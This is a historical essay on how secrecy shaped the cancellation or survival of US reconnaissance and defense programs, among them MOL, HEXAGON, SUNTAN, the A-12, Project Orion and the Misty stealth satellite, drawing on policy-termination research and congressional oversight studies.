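An earlier cost-saving decision had also weakened MOL's position. In February Laird had tentatively decided to replace its two planned uncrewed flights with one more crewed flight, which would save about $20 million. When Nixon asked Edwin Land's panel of science advisers for its opinion in April, the members were annoyed to learn that the Pentagon had set aside the automatic version they had proposed.

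Early in May the panel gave Helms and Packard a stronger argument, according to the space historian Day (2012). It apparently recommended ending the manned program and using DORIAN's optics in an automatic satellite. It wanted the government to spend the savings on another satellite that could send pictures to Earth almost as soon as it took them, without returning film.

At a meeting of MOL's policy committee on 9 May, General Joseph Bleymaier, who ran the program's California office, was still asking for a firm commitment of $525 million for 1970 and $625 million for 1971. An NRO official doubted that anyone would make one. Seamans said that his first job was to save the program.

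### The White House meeting of 17 May

Nixon agreed to hear the Air Force's case in person. He met with Laird, Seamans, Stewart, Kissinger, Mayo and Schlesinger at the White House on Saturday, 17 May. Helms was not there. Two days later, Stewart recorded the meeting in the Department of the Air Force's *Meeting with the President re MOL* (1969).

Seamans said that the government had spent about $1.3 billion on MOL and needed another $1.9 billion to finish it. Perhaps 65,000 people were working on it, including those at small suppliers. He showed Nixon pictures of a Soviet antiaircraft missile to explain why analysts wanted more detail. With more detail they could tell, for example, whether American B-52 bombers could get through at low level. He also said that MOL offered the best chance of getting more detailed pictures during Nixon's presidency, which he assumed would last another seven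 and a half years.

Seamans said that cancelling MOL would be a "bitter pill" for the Air Force and for him. He offered to find money elsewhere in the Air Force budget to keep it going. Stewart recorded the offer as $350 million, though Berger, who cites the same record, gives $250 million. Either amount would have been a large sacrifice, but the Air Force would still have needed more money in 1971, due to be MOL's most expensive year.

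The discussion of alternatives was less orderly. Laird described an automatic satellite with MOL's camera, which officials informally called HEXADOR, as uncertain and a long way off. Mayo and Kissinger, perhaps thinking that Laird meant HEXAGON, reminded Nixon that ending HEXAGON would save $1 billion. Nixon recalled that Helms had argued against ending it. He also knew that Land's panel thought an automatic satellite was feasible, and he complained about scientists who lectured him on international politics.

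At the end of the meeting, Nixon asked Stewart for his opinion. Stewart predicted that if the United States reached an arms agreement with the Soviet Union, the president would press the Air Force to speed up MOL. As they left, Seamans warned Nixon that spending would peak in 1971. Nixon said he understood, but that 1970 was his immediate concern.

The Air Force officials left with some hope. No one recorded exactly when Nixon decided against them. On 4 June he spoke to graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy and defended the armed forces against their critics, which Berger thought was meant to soften the blow. Nixon also told the cadets that there was no justification for wasting money on unnecessary military hardware. Foster telephoned Stewart with the decision the next day.

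### The June options and the order to stop

Foster and the Air Force then prepared papers for Laird on how to carry out the decision. The Department of the Air Force's *MOL Decision* (1969) compares three options.

| Option | Cost in fiscal 1970 | Remaining development cost | Cost per launch | First operational flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the manned program | $525 million | $1,295 million | $130–140 million | July 1972 |
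| Put MOL's camera in an automatic satellite | $250 million | $845–1,045 million | $67–73 million | March 1973 |
| End all work on 15 June | $97 million | $97 million | None | None |

Foster recommended the second option. He thought the automatic satellite would be less capable but could do the essential job. At their best, its pictures would be about as sharp as the crewed version's, although a crew would improve the average by 10 to 20 percent. He also noted that Soviet leaders might object more strongly to a military crew overhead than to an automatic satellite while the two countries were negotiating arms limits.

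The automatic satellite existed only on paper, so its estimates were less certain than MOL's. In mid-April officials had expected to finish it for about $650 million, but seven weeks later they expected to need at least $845 million. Dropping the crew was still expected to save money, because the estimate for finishing the manned program had also risen, from $1,050 million to $1,295 million, and each automatic launch would cost only about half as much as a crewed one.

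On 9 June, Packard signed the order for the Air Force to end MOL, except for camera parts that an automatic satellite could use (Department of Defense, 1969). That exception was secret, and the public announcement left it out. Stewart had told Bleymaier the news on 6 June and instructed him to keep it from his staff until the end of the working day on 9 June. The contractors, Congress and the press would find out on 10 June.

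The officials had also prepared letters to the chairmen of the four committees that handled the defense budget. A classified draft of 5 June, for Laird's signature, asked each chairman for help in "not probing too deeply into the so-called 'MOL experiments'" if his full committee discussed the termination. The Department of Defense (1969) left this request out of the letters it sent under Packard's name on 9 June. Someone may have thought it improper, or unnecessary because the chairmen already knew about the camera. The final letters still made clear what the chairmen should keep to themselves, by telling them that the public announcement would describe the entire program as cancelled.

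The draft answers for the press were just as careful. If a reporter asked whether MOL was really a reconnaissance satellite, the suggested answer was that it "had a classified military mission to perform".

Packard held his press conference at 10:30 a.m. on 10 June. Laird told several committees that the department had to either cut many small programs or end a large one, and that automatic satellites could now do the most important military work in space more cheaply. This was a fair account of the decision, except that it left out the camera. He added that the Air Force had managed MOL well and that "under other circumstances" continuing it would have been fully justified.

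### A mild reaction and thousands of layoffs

Few members of Congress objected. One who did, Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada, complained on 12 June that the government was giving up "the most advanced surveillance system yet conceived" after spending $1.3 billion on it. His wording suggests that the cover story no longer had much force in the Senate.

Critics of military spending welcomed the decision but wanted more cuts. Packard had suggested that ending MOL should satisfy the demand for major new cuts in military research. Senator Thomas McIntyre, who led the subcommittee that oversaw that budget, said the next day that ending MOL was not enough. Nixon's aides apparently also hoped that the decision would reduce opposition to Safeguard, which survived in the Senate by a single vote that August.

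Congress therefore made few of the protests that officials had feared in April. The program's workers had more reason to complain. Between 10 June and 30 September, the main contractors cut the number of people assigned to MOL from 12,966 to 897. McDonnell Douglas, which was building the laboratory and the Gemini capsule, cut its share from 6,263 to 369. Some of these people moved to other work, but in April officials had expected about 12,000 layoffs, including 2,500 at subcontractors. Susan Kasparian, a high school student in California whose father had lost his job, wrote to ask the Secretary of Defense how the government could drop a program after spending so many years and so much money on it.

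MOL's contractors first claimed $137 million in termination costs, which the Air Force negotiated down to $128 million by December. Including these costs and the launch site, MOL cost about $1.5 billion. NASA received a laboratory simulator and its computer, which had cost about $30 million, along with spacesuits and the astronauts' feeding system.

### Why MOL lost

The Vietnam War had squeezed MOL's budget for years, and Berger gives it much of the blame for the cancellation. The program needed its largest sums just as the war was using up the money. Budget pressure explains why Nixon wanted to cancel a large program, but not why he chose MOL, since HEXAGON was also expensive and he nearly cancelled that instead.

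Hostile officials with access to the secrets also only partly explain why MOL was cancelled. Mayo understood both MOL and HEXAGON well enough to attack them effectively. HEXAGON survived because it had strong support from both the CIA and the Pentagon. MOL had only the Pentagon's support, and Packard was never firmly committed to it. Helms could get Nixon to delay a decision by two weeks, but MOL had no comparable ally outside the Defense Department.

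The CIA had a stake in HEXAGON, but people with less to gain had similar doubts about MOL. Selin questioned the value of its pictures, and Land's panel thought that the camera did not need a crew. By June, Foster could report that Helms, Land and Nixon's science adviser all considered such sharp pictures very valuable, but they could believe this without thinking the pictures were worth MOL's cost.

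The substitutes for MOL and HEXAGON probably mattered most. GAMBIT-3 could already do much of MOL's job, and an automatic satellite with the same camera as MOL was expected to do most of the rest for about half the cost per launch. HEXAGON's substitute, CORONA, took much poorer pictures, and the NRO would soon have run out of CORONA satellites. This difference also made it easier for Mayo to change sides, since he could recommend keeping HEXAGON without giving up the savings he wanted.

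Secrecy had a weaker and less consistent effect. It made HEXAGON easier to cancel than MOL on 9 April, but HEXAGON's supporters could still save it because the few people they needed to persuade already knew about it. MOL's public side should have protected it, and fear of protests did so until officials saw how little support it had in Congress. Its public budget then made it more attractive to cancel, because Packard could present the saving to critics in Congress, which he could not have done with a secret satellite.

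The cover story may have reduced support for MOL in Congress, as Hall feared, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Nixon, Mayo, Laird and Packard all knew exactly what the station was for, and Blandford's reaction suggests that telling more people might have lost some supporters as well as gained them. HEXAGON is only one comparison, and it differed from MOL in other ways, most obviously in having no crew. But it is enough to show that greater secrecy does not always make a program more likely to be cancelled, or more likely to survive.

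HEXAGON flew 20 missions between 1971 and 1986. Day concludes that Nixon made the right decision for the right reasons. HEXAGON's success supports the choice to keep it, but it is weaker evidence about whether MOL's pictures would have been worth their cost, and that was never tested.

### Whether MOL could have been saved

People who had worked on MOL argued afterwards about what might have saved it. Some thought the Air Force should have followed General Evans's March 1966 suggestion to fly the station early without its main camera. They believed a program with crews already in orbit would have been harder to stop.

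This is plausible, since a flight would have given the public something to see. But HEXAGON had not flown by 1969 either, and it survived. A station without DORIAN would also have been very close to the duplicate of NASA's work that Benson described, and it would not have answered Mayo's argument about the value of the pictures.

Berger gave more weight to another criticism, which General William Momyer had raised in January 1964. Momyer thought it was risky for the Air Force to rest its whole case for sending people into space on spying, and he wanted it to look for other missions. The Air Force never found one that the Secretary of Defense would accept, so when cheaper satellites took over reconnaissance, the station had no other mission that could justify its cost.

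Keeping the automatic version might have helped MOL with Land's panel, but probably not with Mayo. The automatic version was a modified crewed spacecraft, so each launch would still have cost about $110 million, compared with about $70 million for a satellite designed to fly without people.

The cover story gave no reason to keep the laboratory either. In June 1969 officials drafted an answer in case reporters asked whether it would take actual flights to learn how people could be useful to the military in space. They agreed that some roles might emerge only from experience, but said that NASA's flights had revealed no major new ones and that they expected no surprises.

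## Why secrecy can leave a program without defenders

Nixon nearly cancelled HEXAGON in April 1969, partly because hardly anyone outside the government would have noticed. Research on open programs helps explain why this lack of outside attention mattered. DeLeon (1977) wrote in *A theory of termination in the policy process* that governments find ending programs so unpleasant and politically difficult that scholars have few cases to study.

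An open program gains defenders as it grows. Its workers and suppliers want to keep their income, and members of Congress want to keep the money it brings to their districts. It may also have enthusiasts who like what it does. Each of these people would lose a good deal if the program ended, while each taxpayer would save very little. Most people with a strong reason to get involved therefore want it to continue.

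In "Policy Termination as a Political Process" (1976), Eugene Bardach described policy termination as an especially bitter kind of political contest. He thought programs end either suddenly, usually after a long struggle, or slowly, as their money runs down. In *Afterward* (1997), deLeon still found programs difficult to end, especially when "strange bedfellows" join forces out of self-interest.

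Robert Behn studied Massachusetts's decision to shut its reform schools in *Closing the Massachusetts public training schools* (1976). In "How to Terminate a Public Policy" (1978), he offered a dozen hints to officials who want to end a policy. The first was not to float trial balloons, which are public hints of a plan meant to test how people react. If officials float one, a program's beneficiaries learn of the plan before anyone has made the case against the program, and they have time to organize.

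Secrecy keeps most of these defenders from fighting for the program. Workers without clearance may not know what they are helping to build. Those who do know cannot tell a newspaper, or an uncleared member of Congress, what the country would lose. People who might have formed an alliance never find each other. Officials who want to end the program hardly need Behn's advice, because they can discuss ending it for months without alerting anyone outside a small cleared group. After they decide, those who lose cannot appeal to the public.

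If this is right, secret programs should end quickly and with few objections, sometimes for poor reasons. The histories of two secret spy planes and a partly secret spaceship give this idea some support but also show its limits.

### SUNTAN, the hydrogen aircraft

In early 1956 Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer, offered the Air Force a spy plane that would burn liquid hydrogen. It would fly at about 100,000 feet and two and a half times the speed of sound, and Johnson promised the first one within 18 months. The Air Force had missed its chance to buy his previous spy plane, the U-2, which went to the CIA, and it accepted this offer quickly.

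*Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959* (Sloop, 1978), a history published by NASA, is the main public account of the project, code-named SUNTAN. Only about 25 people had full access. The managers changed the project's numbers from time to time and placed some contracts through unrelated offices. The Air Force built a hydrogen plant in Florida, next to the test center of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, and encouraged local people to think the plant made fertilizer.

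Word got out that the plant handled hydrogen, and a retired colonel in the local civil defense organization feared that someone was building a hydrogen bomb. Security officials had to come from Washington to persuade him to keep quiet. A town might normally lobby to keep a large federal project, but residents here could not lobby for the spy plane because they did not know about it.

SUNTAN also lost Johnson, the defender it most needed, though not because of secrecy. Within about six months, he concluded that his plane could reach targets no more than about 1,240 miles away, but the Air Force wanted at least 1,740 miles. The fuselage was already full of hydrogen, which takes up a lot of room, and the flat wings could not hold any. When Secretary of the Air Force James Douglas asked him in mid-1957 how much the design could grow, Johnson said there was practically no margin.

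The Air Force had approved $95 million for the year beginning in July 1957, but SUNTAN's managers still needed the Air Council, the service's highest management group, to release it. The managers briefed General Curtis LeMay, the new vice chief of staff, before the council took up the request on 22 August. He was horrified at the idea of putting his pilots in a plane full of hydrogen, and he was apparently also under pressure to find money for other projects. On 19 September the managers learned that they would get only $32.3 million. General Samuel Anderson, who ran the Air Force's research command, tried and failed to restore the money. In October the managers stopped work on the aircraft but continued work on the engine.

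The decisive cut therefore took about four weeks, but the project lasted another 17 months. The managers paid for design studies at three other companies, and by March 1958 Boeing had drawn up a design for a larger plane that could reach targets about 2,550 miles away. At an Air Council meeting in June, LeMay argued that the president might never let such a plane fly its missions, in which case the Air Force would be building museum pieces. The council had also given a competing project higher priority.

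A joint Pentagon and CIA committee then reviewed SUNTAN. Its chairman, Edwin Land, also led the panel choosing the CIA's next spy plane. The committee did not share its findings with SUNTAN's managers, so they could not respond to them. The managers guessed what the committee would decide and ended the engine contract in November. In February 1959, still without a formal decision, they asked the Air Force to end the project. A new $27 million hydrogen plant in Florida, the largest in the world, had started work a month earlier, and the space program later made good use of it.

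DeLeon had suggested giving agencies reasons to evaluate their own programs and end the poor ones. SUNTAN's managers did ask to end their own program, but only because they were tired of waiting, which is closer to what Bardach called a long whimper.

Most of the people Sloop consulted thought the government had spent about $100 million. Norman Appold, the project's manager, and Richard Horner, a former Air Force assistant secretary for research, thought the total was closer to $250 million. To disguise the spending, the Air Force had sent the money through so many channels that nobody knows the true total.

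Participants also disagreed about why SUNTAN ended. Johnson blamed the short range and the difficulty of supplying hydrogen around the world. Appold pointed to the political risk of flying over the Soviet Union. Ralph Nunziato, who had followed the project from the Pentagon, thought the reason was purely economic, since the next phase would have cost about $150 million.

Concerns about range probably best explain the 1957 cut. They explain the 1958 decision less well, because Boeing's design had addressed them, at least on paper. By then money and politics probably mattered more. Secrecy may have made both decisions easier, since SUNTAN's known defenders were Air Force officers who could not seek outside support. But an open project would also have struggled after its own designer turned against it.

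### The A-12 OXCART

The CIA's next spy plane is a better test because it worked. In August 1959 a joint CIA and Pentagon panel chose Johnson's A-12, code-named OXCART, which burned a conventional type of fuel and flew at more than three times the speed of sound. According to *Archangel*, by the CIA's chief historian (Robarge, 2012), Lockheed first quoted $96.6 million for 12 aircraft. By November 1963 the government had spent $400 million and needed another $300 million, although the order had grown to 15 aircraft, including some for the Air Force.

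The Air Force had also ordered the SR-71, a two-seat version of the A-12. It flew slightly lower and slower but carried more kinds of sensors. In November 1965, the month the CIA declared the A-12 ready for missions, the Bureau of the Budget questioned the need for both fleets and recommended closing the A-12 program by September 1966. McNamara refused, probably because the SR-71 would not be ready by then.

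A study group with one official each from the budget bureau, the Pentagon and the CIA then worked out alternatives, and on 12 December 1966 four men met to choose between them. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, voted to end the program. So did Charles Schultze, the budget director, and Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser. Helms, the CIA director, wanted to store the A-12s and share the SR-71s with the Air Force.

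Helms then heard that the SR-71 had serious technical problems. He now wanted to keep the A-12s and asked Schultze to hold the recommendation until they could meet again. The budget bureau sent it to President Johnson anyway, according to McIninch's CIA account, *The Oxcart Story*. On 28 December Johnson ordered the program to end by 1 January 1968.

The president's order came 16 days after the vote. More than 2,000 people worked on the program, and the plane had not yet flown a mission. This is close to what the theory predicts, since one dissenter could not delay the decision even with new evidence.

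But word of the decision slowly spread among people with clearance, and the A-12 became more useful. It first flew over North Vietnam on 31 May 1967. In less than two months, its photographs had convinced analysts that North Vietnam did not have the surface-to-surface missiles the White House had feared. McIninch writes that "high officials commenced to feel some disquiet" about losing the plane. They included Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, important members of Congress, and two groups of presidential advisers. Some of them might have objected in 1966 if they had known about the plan, though the successful missions also gave them a new reason to object.

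In October and November 1967 the two planes flew the same routes along the Mississippi River, about an hour apart, so that intelligence officials could compare the results. The A-12 had the better camera, but the SR-71 collected types of intelligence that the A-12 could not. The results were inconclusive, and the government kept part of the A-12 fleet until June 1968. Helms appealed again in April. On 16 May the new Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, reaffirmed the original decision, and Johnson agreed five days later.

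The dispute had lasted two and a half years. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes it as a bureaucratic battle among the CIA, the Air Force, the NRO and the budget bureau. Secrecy made the December 1966 vote easier to carry out, but it did not prevent a long fight among people who already knew about the plane.

The public could not take part in that fight. In February 1964 Johnson had announced a fast new aircraft called the "A-11", and the Air Force displayed an interceptor built from the same design, but the CIA's version remained secret. When A-12s crashed in January 1967 and June 1968, the government told the press that it had lost SR-71s. At an awards ceremony on 26 June 1968, five days after the last A-12 had flown into storage, the pilots' wives found out what their husbands had been doing.

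Publicity might not have saved the A-12. The public knew about the YF-12A, an interceptor from the same designer that faced the same wartime budget. The Air Force once imagined buying as many as 100 of them. Lockheed built three before McNamara cancelled the program in early 1968 to save money, a few months before the A-12 program ended.

The SR-71 later lost its own supporters. In the late 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's chief of staff and important House intelligence committee staff favored retiring it, mainly because it was expensive and satellites could do most of its work. The Air Force retired it in 1990. Congress paid to bring a few back in the mid-1990s, which it would have been less likely to do for a secret aircraft.

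The SR-71 and the budget were probably the main reasons for the A-12's retirement. Robarge blames financial pressure and the rivalry between the CIA and the Air Force, and McIninch also thinks the reasons were chiefly financial. The CIA had built the plane to photograph the Soviet Union, but satellites had already taken over that job. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, concluded that the A-12 was out of date before it flew its first mission.

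Helms's main argument for keeping the A-12 depended on its secrecy. He told the Pentagon in 1968 that the country needed a covert reconnaissance force under civilian control, which the Air Force could not provide.

### Project Orion

Orion was a design for a spaceship that would throw nuclear bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the explosions, with shock absorbers to protect the crew. Physicists and engineers at General Atomic, a company in San Diego, began work in the spring of 1958 under Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer. They never built the ship, but they tested components and designed a version that could carry eight people and 100 tons of cargo to Mars and back. In *Death of a Project* (1965), Freeman Dyson, one of the physicists, put the total cost at only $10 million over seven years.

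Orion was never as secret as SUNTAN. The public learned of Orion's existence in July 1958, according to George Dyson (2001), Freeman's son. Its technical details stayed classified for another six years.

This partial secrecy deprived Orion of its most natural sponsor, NASA, which was responsible for peaceful space exploration. Congress had told the agency to stay away from military work, and NASA's leaders did not want the nuisance of a classified project. The Pentagon's research agency supported Orion at first but dropped it in 1960. Taylor then turned to the Air Force, which could pay only for projects with a direct military purpose.

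Air Force officials sympathized with Orion's plan to explore the planets, but they had to justify its funding by describing military uses. McNamara and his research director, Harold Brown, found those uses either unconvincing or undesirable and refused to let the project grow. Orion's defenders could not rely on their best argument, planetary exploration, much as MOL's officers could not tell most of Congress about the camera, though the Air Force's funding rules hurt Orion more than secrecy did.

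In 1963 the United States signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. According to Dyson, most of the treaty's supporters had never heard of Orion, and those who had usually saw it as one more Air Force plan to extend the arms race. They could do the project great harm without considering its value. Dyson knew exactly how much Orion meant to him, but he still testified for the treaty in the Senate. He later told Retro Report that the treaty "meant death to Orion".

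The Air Force announced in 1964 that it would continue the project only if NASA made a serious contribution. In October James Nance, who had succeeded Taylor as director, got the basic technical facts declassified. Some engineers became interested, but scientists did not. NASA decided in December not to support the project, and the decision became public in January 1965.

Two months was little time to find allies, and earlier declassification might have helped. But Dyson gives other reasons for the scientists' indifference. Many had just seen NASA turn down their own telescopes and instruments, and had little enthusiasm for an engine that would cost billions of dollars and might take them to Jupiter in 15 years. NASA's leaders also feared that the public would imagine a shipload of bombs exploding and destroying half of Florida.

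More publicity might have gained Orion opponents as well as supporters, because of its radioactive fallout. Dyson had calculated that the fallout would do little harm compared with coal mining or traffic accidents, but he recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that it was clearly going to be the main obstacle. The treaty and the lack of a military use explain Orion's end better than secrecy does.

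DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, gives three reasons for ending programs: cost, inefficiency and political ideology. He thought ideology was the most important. Something like ideology affected Orion, because the treaty's supporters were generally committed to military restraint. But the officials who ended SUNTAN and the A-12 argued mostly about money, performance and the risks of flying over other countries. Secrecy may encourage such arguments by keeping out people who would support or oppose a program on principle, though two spy plane programs are limited evidence for this.

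### When insiders are enough

Each of these programs still had people who fought for it. Cleared defenders are few, but some can speak directly to the president. In 1966 the committee that approved sensitive intelligence operations turned down five CIA requests to send the A-12 to Asia. Helms raised the deployment at lunch with Johnson on 16 May 1967, and Johnson approved it that day. No public campaign could have worked so fast, and the missions that followed helped keep the plane in service for five more months. Contractors can also lobby officials and members of Congress who hold the right clearances, as some have done for secret satellites.

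A secret program therefore depends heavily on the rank of its few defenders. SUNTAN's management team was a colonel, a lieutenant colonel, a major and a captain, and the vice chief of staff of the Air Force opposed them. A group of physicists and a company director defended Orion, while the director of the CIA defended the A-12.

Even Helms could not save the A-12, which the Pentagon wanted to replace. A year later, he and the Pentagon together saved HEXAGON.

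## Why secrecy can leave a program without effective critics

The few people who saved HEXAGON could have used the same access to protect a program that deserved to end. Secrecy keeps out both defenders and critics of a program, and it may keep out critics more thoroughly.

Secrecy can leave a program without effective critics because of who gets clearance. Those who design, build, run or use a secret system need clearance to do their jobs, and most of them benefit from the system. A contractor earns money from it, and an agency gets a bigger budget. A critic such as an economist or a rival engineer usually can't show a need to know, and the officials who judge that need often come from the agency that runs the program. Members of Congress have a better claim to access, but few sit on the committees that oversee secret programs.

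Critics of a secret program also mostly have to work alone, while critics of open programs help each other. When an auditor publishes an open program's cost overrun, for example, a newspaper can report it and a senator can quote the newspaper.

If secrecy mainly silences critics, we would expect some secret programs to continue for years after well-informed people have decided they aren't worth the money. This seems to have happened with a stealth satellite that Congress fought over in the early 2000s.

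### A satellite designed to disappear

Ordinary spy satellites follow predictable orbits, so other countries can hide things when one passes over. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, showed how easy the prediction is in *Sayonara, Misty* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). He used amateur observers' data to work out, in one afternoon, when four American satellites had passed over Iran's nuclear sites. A satellite that radar and telescopes could not find would avoid this problem.

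The Reagan administration decided in 1983 to build stealth satellites, according to a book excerpt by the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson in the National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004). The administration also wanted to protect American satellites from Soviet weapons. The space shuttle Atlantis put the first stealth satellite, code-named Misty, into orbit on 1 March 1990.

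Secrecy had already excluded some useful critics. The CIA engineers behind the Misty satellite asked another CIA office, whose analysts thought Soviet radars and cameras were not good enough to track it. But the program was so tightly restricted that the engineers did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory or several other agencies with experience in tracking satellites. Richelson thought the laboratory's engineers might have given a different answer. After the launch, four civilian observers in Europe and Canada found the satellite and worked out its orbit. They lost track of it around November 1990, so it may have been better hidden after that.

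A second satellite followed in 1999, according to Richelson. The dispute in Congress was about the next one.

### Two votes to end it

On 8 December 2004, Senator John D. Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that he would oppose that year's intelligence bill because of one program. He called the program unjustified, wasteful and dangerous to national security, but did not say what it was. He said the Senate had voted to end it in each of the past two years, but House and Senate negotiators had overruled the Senate both times in the appropriations conference, which settles the spending bill.

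Senator Ron Wyden added that the committee had raised concerns for four years and had twice voted unanimously to cancel the program. He said independent reviews had found that it would not fill any major intelligence gap, and independent estimates showed that it would greatly exceed its budget. He also said that changes in adversaries' practices had weakened the original reason for the program, and that other programs could match its abilities at far less cost and technical risk.

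The Federation of American Scientists has reproduced these speeches from the *Congressional Record*. The critics' case was about as strong as they could hope for, because senators of both parties had studied the secret details and agreed with each other. They still lost because, as Wyden explained, the administration had requested the money, the appropriators had already provided it, and the House wanted the program to continue.

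Rockefeller, Wyden, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin refused to sign the final version of the bill. The committee's 13 other senators approved it, according to CBS News' *Senators Slam Mystery Spy Project*. Their approval did not necessarily mean they had changed their minds about the program. The bill covered a whole year of the intelligence agencies' work, and rejecting it over one program would have been drastic.

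Wyden said he wished more of his colleagues knew the details and invited them to ask the committee's staff for a briefing. In an open dispute, he could have given his evidence in the speech. Rockefeller said he would probably ask for a closed session of the Senate if the program came up again the next year.

People outside the government had so little information that they first discussed the wrong issue. Because Rockefeller had called the program dangerous, experts told CBS News that it might be a satellite armed to destroy attackers. John Pike, a defense analyst, warned that such weapons could start an arms race in space. The next day Rockefeller's office explained that he had meant the danger of wasting money that other intelligence programs needed.

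The Washington Post identified the program a few days after the speech. Government officials told the newspaper that it was the next Misty satellite, according to Arms Control Wonk's *SpySat Revealed* (2004). Its projected cost had reportedly risen from $5 billion to about $9.5 billion.

The press also reported that the Senate committee had endorsed an alternative that relied more on high-flying unmanned aircraft. In Democracy Now!'s *Senate Democrats Protest Top Secret Spy Satellite Project* (2004), Richelson said that buying many such aircraft might save money. But satellites operate continuously and air defenses can't reach them, so he thought someone would have to analyze which targets the aircraft could safely cover. The public could now discuss that question, but only people with clearance had the figures to answer it.

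Speaking out also carried risks. The NRO asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation into the disclosures. Security officials had approved Rockefeller's remarks in advance, but Republican leaders still considered disciplining the senators, according to *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* (Starks, 2007).

### What McConnell cancelled

The program came under review again in 2005. John Negroponte, the first Director of National Intelligence, examined it while preparing his budget recommendations, as Lewis noted in *FIA joins Misty on SpySat Budget Scaffold*. It survived until his successor, Mike McConnell, took over in February 2007.

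On 19 June 2007, McConnell ended a speech at a conference on workplace diversity with a joke. He said people had advised him to start his new job by killing a multibillion-dollar program and firing somebody important. He said he had done the first and was still looking for someone to fire. He refused to say which program he meant.

The official record therefore includes the senators' objections and McConnell's statement that he had ended a large program, but it doesn't connect them. Starks reported that Pike and two other analysts, Loren Thompson and Steven Aftergood, thought McConnell meant the Misty successor. Thompson's information came from someone in the industry.

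Reporters soon had better evidence than the analysts' guesses. Mazzetti (2007) wrote in *Spy Director Ends Program on Satellites* that government officials had confirmed the cancelled program was Misty. In an article published by Fox News, the Associated Press separately confirmed that the program had been cut. The identification is probably correct, although it rests on unnamed officials. The cost figures also come from the press. They are estimates for the whole program and don't show how much the government had spent by June 2007.

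According to Mazzetti, McConnell had decided the system was not worth its cost. The Senate committee had said much the same in 2004. Since then, several powerful supporters had left office, including Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, his intelligence under secretary, Stephen Cambone, and the CIA director, Porter Goss. Cambone's replacement, James Clapper, was more skeptical. The House had also changed its position. Representative Heather Wilson said its latest intelligence bill ended a satellite program it had previously supported, though she would not confirm which one. She thought most of those involved had reached the same conclusion at about the same time, because of the program's cost, schedule and performance.

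Some people in Congress doubted that the program was over. Representative Peter Hoekstra pointed out that its allies could restore it in another bill, and that the White House had not yet sent Congress a revised budget. He also asked what would replace the program. Its supporters had a serious argument too. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a test that January, and a satellite that an enemy couldn't find would be harder to shoot down.

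Nearly four years passed between the committee's first attempt to end the program, in September 2003, and McConnell's speech. Weapons programs that aren't secret can also survive for years after well-informed people turn against them, so the delay alone doesn't show that secrecy was responsible. Wyden's speech is better evidence, because he had a strong argument and colleagues who might have agreed with him, but he could not make the argument to them in public.

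### Contractors, critics and Congress

Aftergood, who studied government secrecy, told Starks that secret contracts are unfair because the companies that benefit have clearance and outside critics do not. He expected the contractors to lobby Congress to keep the satellite.

The political scientist Zegart (2011), in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, found that secrecy also hampers companies' lobbying. They could lobby publicly for the $28 billion F-22 fighter or a $40 billion fleet of refueling aircraft, but had to lobby privately for a secret satellite. Members of Congress can't hold a fundraiser to celebrate a satellite that the government doesn't acknowledge. Former staff told Zegart that intelligence drew much less lobbying than open weapons programs.

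Both observations can be true, because secrecy weakens the contractors' lobbying but also leaves outside critics with almost no information to use in theirs. A modest lobbying effort by a company may then succeed, especially if the agency also wants the program.

Zegart interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and she blamed much of the weak oversight on Congress itself. Members of the intelligence committees get little reward from voters for difficult work that they can't discuss. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. The House limits how long members can serve on its intelligence committee. Only 5 percent of them had stayed for ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on the House Armed Services Committee. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that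 learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term. (The Senate abolished its term limit in 2005.)

The committees also had little outside help. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had been unable to audit the CIA and many other intelligence agencies for more than 40 years because the agencies and the Justice Department opposed such audits. Members had to read secret papers in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half did.

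Even a well-informed intelligence committee can lose to the appropriators. In fiscal year 2010, the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per person. Senator Kit Bond said the subcommittee usually spent about 20 minutes on the whole intelligence bill. An agency that fails to convince the intelligence committee can quietly go to these overworked appropriators, who may find it easiest to approve the request. In other fields, the losing committee could object in public and propose an amendment on the Senate floor.

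Zegart used the stealth satellite as an example of this problem, but she also found that critics sometimes win. A staff member told her in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in the previous five years. Two had ended, though only after being funded for "longer than they should have been".

She did not think that ending secrecy would solve the problem, because most members of Congress would still not know enough to ask good questions even if agencies told them everything at once. Her warning against blaming secrecy for every failure is reasonable, but secrecy is part of the reason members know so little. In agriculture, by contrast, farmers and their organizations give legislators free information and reward them for using it.

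*Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* gives a more favorable picture of Congress. It examines secret American operations to overthrow foreign governments and finds that congressional attention made presidents more reluctant to use them. But members mostly paid attention because of conflicts over abuses of presidential power. A satellite that costs too much and does too little is less likely to provoke such a conflict.

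### Hiding the Manhattan Project from Congress

The satellite's main critics knew what the program was, but during the Second World War most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing that the United States was building one.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, at first used money that Congress had provided for other Army work. By 1944 this was no longer enough. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what it was for. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who investigated the funding, described this in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

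Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, the president's main science adviser, told a few congressional leaders about the atomic bomb and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions. They brought General George Marshall to the House meeting, where he made a strong impression. One senator received his invitation by telephone an hour before the Senate meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the debates in both houses and found nobody who questioned the funding.

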